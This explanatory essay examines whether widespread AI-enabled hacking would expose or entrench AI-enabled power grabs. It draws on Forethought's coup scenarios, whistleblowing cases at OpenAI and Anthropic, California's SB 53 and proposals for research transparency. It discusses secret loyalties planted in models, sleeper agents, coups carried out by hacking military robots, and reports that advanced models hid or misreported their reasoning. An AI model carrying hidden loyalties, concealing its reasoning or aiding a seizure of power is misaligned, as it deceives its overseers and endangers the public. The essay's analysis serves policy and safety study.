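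Companies have also tightened their own security. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the delay, so the delay is poor evidence that the Cathedral intrusion changed anything. Better security would protect Anthropic's customers and make its models harder to steal, but it would give outsiders no new way to question the company and could make it less likely that evidence of misconduct leaks.

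## Would pervasive intrusion check or worsen AI-enabled concentration of power?

The importance of an AI company's ability to hide its conduct depends on what it might do unseen. Some researchers fear AI-enabled concentration of power, in which a small group gains lasting control over a state, an economy or a key technology because AI replaces the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation such a group would once have needed.

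AI may also make breaking into most systems so easy that few institutions can keep their records secret. Such pervasive intrusion could expose a plot to seize power before it succeeds, or the plotters could use it themselves. It does not exist yet, so the evidence comes from forecasts, earlier leaks and the first disputes inside AI companies.

### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three ways AI could help one person or a small group seize a country. It concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. According to the report, AI was far from that level in April 2025.

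One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Today, a president who orders the army to close parliament needs thousands of people to obey. If AI systems replaced those people and were trained to put the president's orders above the law, nobody would be left to refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president installs such systems throughout the government even though there is an outcry in the press and some officials resign.

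Secret loyalties are harder to notice. The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to later models. If the company later supplied the army, the army's weapons might follow normal orders for years and then obey the company's chief executive. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them.

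The last danger is exclusive access, in which a handful of executives or officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a takeover or hack the army's robots.

| Route | Does it depend on secrecy? | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | No | Plans to misuse it |
| Secret loyalties | Yes | The instructions, code and training data that created them |
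| Exclusive access | Partly, because outsiders may know who leads but not by how much | Internal test results, and who uses the best models for what |

Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that she also worries about slower changes. AI could make a few companies enormously rich, and events could move too fast for the public to understand them. Leaks would do little to stop those companies from buying influence, since they can do it openly. Leaks might help the public understand events, or add to the confusion.

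### What a break-in could reveal

Intrusion looks most useful against secret loyalties. Human conspirators who fear leaks can stop writing things down, as Carpenter pointed out in her criticism of Assange, but a chief executive who plots with AI systems has to instruct them through a computer. The systems also have to exchange code and messages with each other. Grimes's model suggests that a plot involving so few people could stay secret for years, but an intruder could discover it without any of them talking.

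The plotter could still delete the logs or use computers with no outside connection. Stealing the finished model might not expose a secret loyalty either, because nobody can find one just by reading the weights. The thief would have to test the model, which might behave normally until the right person gave an order. Forethought thinks auditors looking for secret loyalties also need the training data, and ideally the training code and its change history. An intruder who found a message ordering the hidden loyalty would have much better evidence than one who took only the weights.

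Hidden capabilities would be easier to expose, because a single page of internal test results might be enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that companies typically announce a major new ability three to nine months after they first have it. It expects this delay to grow as AI gets closer to matching the best humans at every mental task.

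AI could also help people make use of what leaks. If the average document in the Panama Papers has 500 words and an AI model costs a dollar per 750,000 words, reading all 11.5 million documents would cost about $7,700. A local newspaper could afford that, though it would still need people to check the results. AI at that price would also have helped with the military manuals from WikiLeaks that journalists ignored in 2008.

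But reading the files was not the main obstacle to accountability in most of the important cases. Researchers and reporters read the Xinjiang Police Files closely, but no Chinese official is known to have lost a job over them. If ten large leaks came out every week, the same few courts and parliamentary committees would have to deal with all of them. AI would also help a spy agency or a blackmailer search stolen files for a useful secret.

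Another argument for intrusion as a check is that the leading company will find it harder to pull far ahead if rivals learn how it trains its models. Suppose a company is twelve months ahead of its competitors, half because of better methods and half because it has more chips. Publishing its methods would cut the lead to six months, but only for competitors that already own many chips. A thief who works for one government would share the methods only with that government. The United States and China might then stay level with each other while power inside each country became more concentrated.

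### Who would be able to intrude

The company with the best AI for breaking into systems probably also has the best AI for keeping others out. It can choose whom to protect first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. With a large enough lead, it could read everyone else's records and keep its own secret.

Intrusion could even be the means of carrying out a coup. Forethought describes officials who use superior hacking tools to disable some of the army's robots and take control of the rest. The variety of systems in an army makes this less plausible, but they might share the same flaws if AI from a single project designed most of them in a hurry. The plotters might not need to compromise every system, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

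So far, however, the leading AI companies have failed to keep everyone out, as Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic showed. A defender has to protect every supplier and every old account, because an attacker needs only one opening. Whether outsiders can get in depends largely on how far the best AI is ahead of the AI that other people can use. Many outsiders can probably find a way in if the gap is two months, but perhaps none can if it is two years.

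Intruders may keep what they find to themselves, as government hackers usually do. The AI Futures Project notes that the Manhattan Project hid its work on the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. An AI project's secrets could likewise reach rival spies but not the voters and legislators who could restrain the project.

Forgeries would make publication less effective. Suppose journalists receive one genuine set of damaging files for every nine invented with AI. If they can't check them, they should give each set only a 10% chance of being real, and a guilty official can safely call the genuine one a fake. Journalists can check some emails, because many mail servers attach a digital signature to outgoing messages. In 2016, security researchers used these signatures to confirm that some of the Podesta emails were genuine. But a memo or a log of an AI system's instructions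 usually has no such signature, so reporters would need a second source inside the company.

Stolen model weights pose a different danger, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to drop its refusals and then use it for cyberattacks or to help build weapons. Forethought rates the risk of a coup as very high when only one actor has a dangerous capability. Giving everyone the capability would lower that risk, but terrorists would have it too. Forethought therefore prefers to share the most dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies, such as auditors and both branches of government, and to monitor how they use them, but a thief is unlikely to restrict access this way.

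Frequent break-ins would also give governments a reason to classify AI research or move all of it into one state project. Forethought expects such proposals partly because of the threat of theft by terrorists and rival states. A single project would have no competitors able to examine its models for secret loyalties, and the army would depend on it for all its AI.

Washington's lasting restrictions after the 2010 leaks make this fear plausible. A government could centralise AI without a leak, and it might have good reasons to worry about theft. But every successful intrusion would make secrecy easier to argue for.

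### Brin and Schneier on equal exposure

Pervasive intrusion would expose ordinary people as well as institutions. In his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, the writer David Brin imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can watch the footage, while in the other any citizen can, and there are cameras inside police headquarters too. Brin argued that surveillance technology will spread whatever the law says, so people should demand the power to watch the powerful in return.

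The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in a 2008 essay that equal exposure doesn't produce equal power. A police officer who learns your name can search for you in a database, open a file on you or put you on a watch list, but you can do nothing comparable with the officer's name. Schneier thought the state should be open, while people should have privacy from it. Brin answered that privacy laws seldom stop the rich and powerful from watching others, and that people had won their freedom largely by insisting on watching them in return.

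If hackers published all the emails in a small town, everyone would lose the same amount of privacy, but some people could act on what they learned sooner than others. A landlord could find out which of his tenants was organising a rent strike and give her notice the following week. The tenants could find out that the mayor had let the landlord ignore the fire code, but complaining would not help them soon if the mayor appoints the inspectors and the next election is three years away.

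The history of leaks mostly supports Schneier. Publishing the diplomatic cables embarrassed officials, but it also drove an Ethiopian journalist abroad. The Belarusian police could still arrest people after the Cyber Partisans had copied their files. An AI system that reads every message in a country would help a government find its critics long before a protest began.

Brin still has a good point that a ban on hacking would stop many journalists and few spies, so it could leave the public as the only people unable to look. But he wanted citizens to have reliable access to what the powerful do. Pervasive intrusion would not give them that, because people with the best AI would see the most and could decide what everyone else saw.

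### Automation and whistleblowing

Many of the leaks that changed laws or company policies came from employees or contractors. Snowden, Manning, Kieber and Haugen all had access because an institution needed them to do a job. Hadshar points out that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon currently needs many other people to cooperate. Any of them might refuse, resign or call a reporter.

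Automation removes these people one by one. Suppose 400 researchers work on an AI company's main model. As AI takes over their tasks, the company stops hiring, and those who remain need to see less of each other's work. After a few years, perhaps 15 people understand what the newest model can do, and the chief executive has chosen all of them. This can happen without sinister motives, because the AI is cheaper and a company that kept its researchers might fall behind competitors that automated.

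AI systems could in principle also act as whistleblowers. Forethought suggests configuring them to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. It also suggests that companies keep records of how their staff use AI for others to review. But the leader most likely to attempt a coup may also control how the company trains its models. Such a leader could train a model to stay quiet, unless several other people had to approve the change.

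Companies might instead use some of the savings to hire more people to supervise their AI. But human staff would then be there because the company chose to keep them or a law required it, not because the company needed their labour.

Intrusion could partly replace the whistleblowers lost when AI agents take over employees' work, since hackers can still steal documents that nobody inside would leak. But it is a poor substitute, because an employee can explain what a document means, give evidence in court and leave out the names of innocent people. An employee may also notice that something is wrong when no single document proves it.

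Government involvement could make whistleblowing even harder. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to share their secrets with the White House early. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might be alarmed and shut it down, but one who had already approved it would be more likely to call the whistleblower a traitor, and could help the company suppress or discredit the story.

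### Insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic

For now, AI companies have many human employees, and some of them object to what they see. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that the decision was unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

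Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also feared OpenAI would retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied.

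In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they followed the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to the press. They write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, because behaviour that was normal one month could get them fired the next. OpenAI has not described the alleged breach in detail, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a written rule that people in their position routinely ignored.

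That fear doesn't depend on whether the dismissals were fair. An employee who is unsure of the rules will tell outside investigators less, even when the company invited them in. METR could correct the first account of the Hugging Face attack only because people inside the company helped it.

Six weeks after the dismissals, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI still spoke to the news site Axios. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Her sources said the models were hard to control in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

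Two dozen sources is a lot for one story, but they were anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Readers also had no documents to check. The story still gave the public a warning, without any hacking, about models that nobody outside the companies could examine.

Some people at the companies wanted to keep future models for internal use only, for safety reasons, and they may have been right that release was too dangerous. But this would also bring the companies closer to the danger of exclusive access that Forethought describes, in which only a few firms, and perhaps a few people within them, have the best AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

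### What California's law protects

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American state law on AI whistleblowers. It requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also bans AI companies from punishing certain employees who report such risks to the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the law a big improvement but says its whistleblower protections only partly succeed.

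Any employee can safely report a breach of the law itself, such as a false statement about safety. If the company has broken no law, only employees responsible for dealing with serious safety incidents are protected, and it is unclear how many people that covers. They must also be reporting a danger that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An engineer who expects 40 deaths would therefore be protected only if the company had broken some other rule.

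The law counts only a few kinds of catastrophe, including help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes that an AI commits without human supervision, and loss of control. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a cyberattack that a person orders an AI to carry out does not qualify, however large. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about coups, because a chief executive who planted a secret loyalty in an AI would be directing it. An engineer who found the loyalty might therefore have to show that the company had lied in public or broken another law.

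Protection also depends on whom the whistleblower tells. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, protected employees may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, so this section would probably not protect a researcher who took the same concern to METR. If the federal government were part of a secret project, an employee who went to a federal authority could be reporting the project to someone involved in it.

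California can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every 11 minutes. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Late amendments to the bill created some of these gaps. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty for other violations from $10 million to $1 million. Another amendment kept risk assessments of internal models from the public, so companies give only confidential summaries to a state office. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, is harsher about the amendments than the institute is about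 the final law.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face either. Nine days after that article, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose compulsory independent checks and auditors who would work inside AI companies. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) says that the proposals were due on 16 November and that California still had no law requiring AI companies to accept an audit.

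Better internal channels for complaints might reduce leaks. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most whistleblowers go to the press only after trying internal channels without success. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a row over contracts that seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. Staff complaints went through the legal department, which would also have to defend the company against them.

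### Publishing research while locking up the weights

Governments could also require AI companies to disclose their work, so that the public would not have to rely on leaks. The most ambitious plan of this kind, AI 2040, assumes that the United States and China agree to slow AI down and to check each other's data centres. Under its preferred regime, total research transparency, companies would publish nearly all of their algorithms, code and experiments but keep model weights and some training data secret.

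Data could leave a research centre at only about one megabyte per second. At that speed, five terabytes of model weights would take almost 58 days to send, even using the whole connection. A public database would also hold a copy of everything the centre sent, so a thief would have to disguise the weights for two months in data that anyone could inspect.

Two stricter regimes would publish less. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work at a secure site but could go home, and auditors would release edited reports. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors would live there and could tell outsiders almost nothing. The table gives the proposal's estimates of how much progress in algorithms would leak anyway.

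| Regime | What the public sees | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---:|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Edited reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | 14% |

The 67% figure is below 100% partly because some progress comes from large sets of training data that would stay inside the project. The 47% figure is high because researchers can carry good ideas out in their heads. If a project made ten equally useful discoveries, filtered transparency would protect only two more of them than full publication, and the public would lose most of its view of the work. Keeping eight or nine of them secret would mean confining the researchers. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts, so the difference between 67% and 47% could easily be wrong.

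Publication of this kind has clear advantages over a forced leak. Readers know the files are genuine, nobody publishes a dissident's private messages, and the model weights stay secure. It would also work against secret loyalties, because outsiders could examine every stage of a model's training. It would do less to constrain a president who openly demands loyal AI, though judges would at least have a record of how the company had trained the AI.

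Publication would have drawbacks too. Rivals and secret projects would learn most of the methods. Companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad, because they could no longer hide the results. The biggest problem is that leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan, which, unlike a forced leak, needs their consent.

The AI Futures Project has suggested a smaller step that would not need a treaty. Companies would publish the test scores of their best internal models and their reasons for thinking them safe. They would also let at least ten thousand outside researchers use the models under close monitoring. Companies that refused would keep their secrets, but outsiders would know they had refused.

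### How the outcomes differ

Pervasive intrusion seems most likely to restrain power when no group has much better AI than the rest and journalists and courts are free to act. It seems most likely to entrench power when one company or government is far ahead in AI, because that leader could read its opponents' messages, keep its own secret and publish whatever hurt its critics. The outcomes in the table are judgements based on earlier cases and forecasts.

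| Who can break in | Who publishes | Can any body punish? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many groups | Journalists, after checking the files | Yes | Some plots fail, and some rules change |
| Many groups | Journalists abroad | No | The world learns the facts, while the rulers hunt for the source |
| Many groups | Anyone, without checks | Yes | Some real scandals emerge among forgeries, and private people suffer |
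| Rival governments | Nobody | Yes, but it learns nothing | Rivals gain influence, and the public stays ignorant |
| One company or government with a large lead | The intruder, selectively | No | The leader blackmails or discredits opponents and becomes harder to remove |
| Nobody, because the weights and private data are secure | AI companies, because the law requires it | Yes | Outsiders can examine the research with less risk of misuse |
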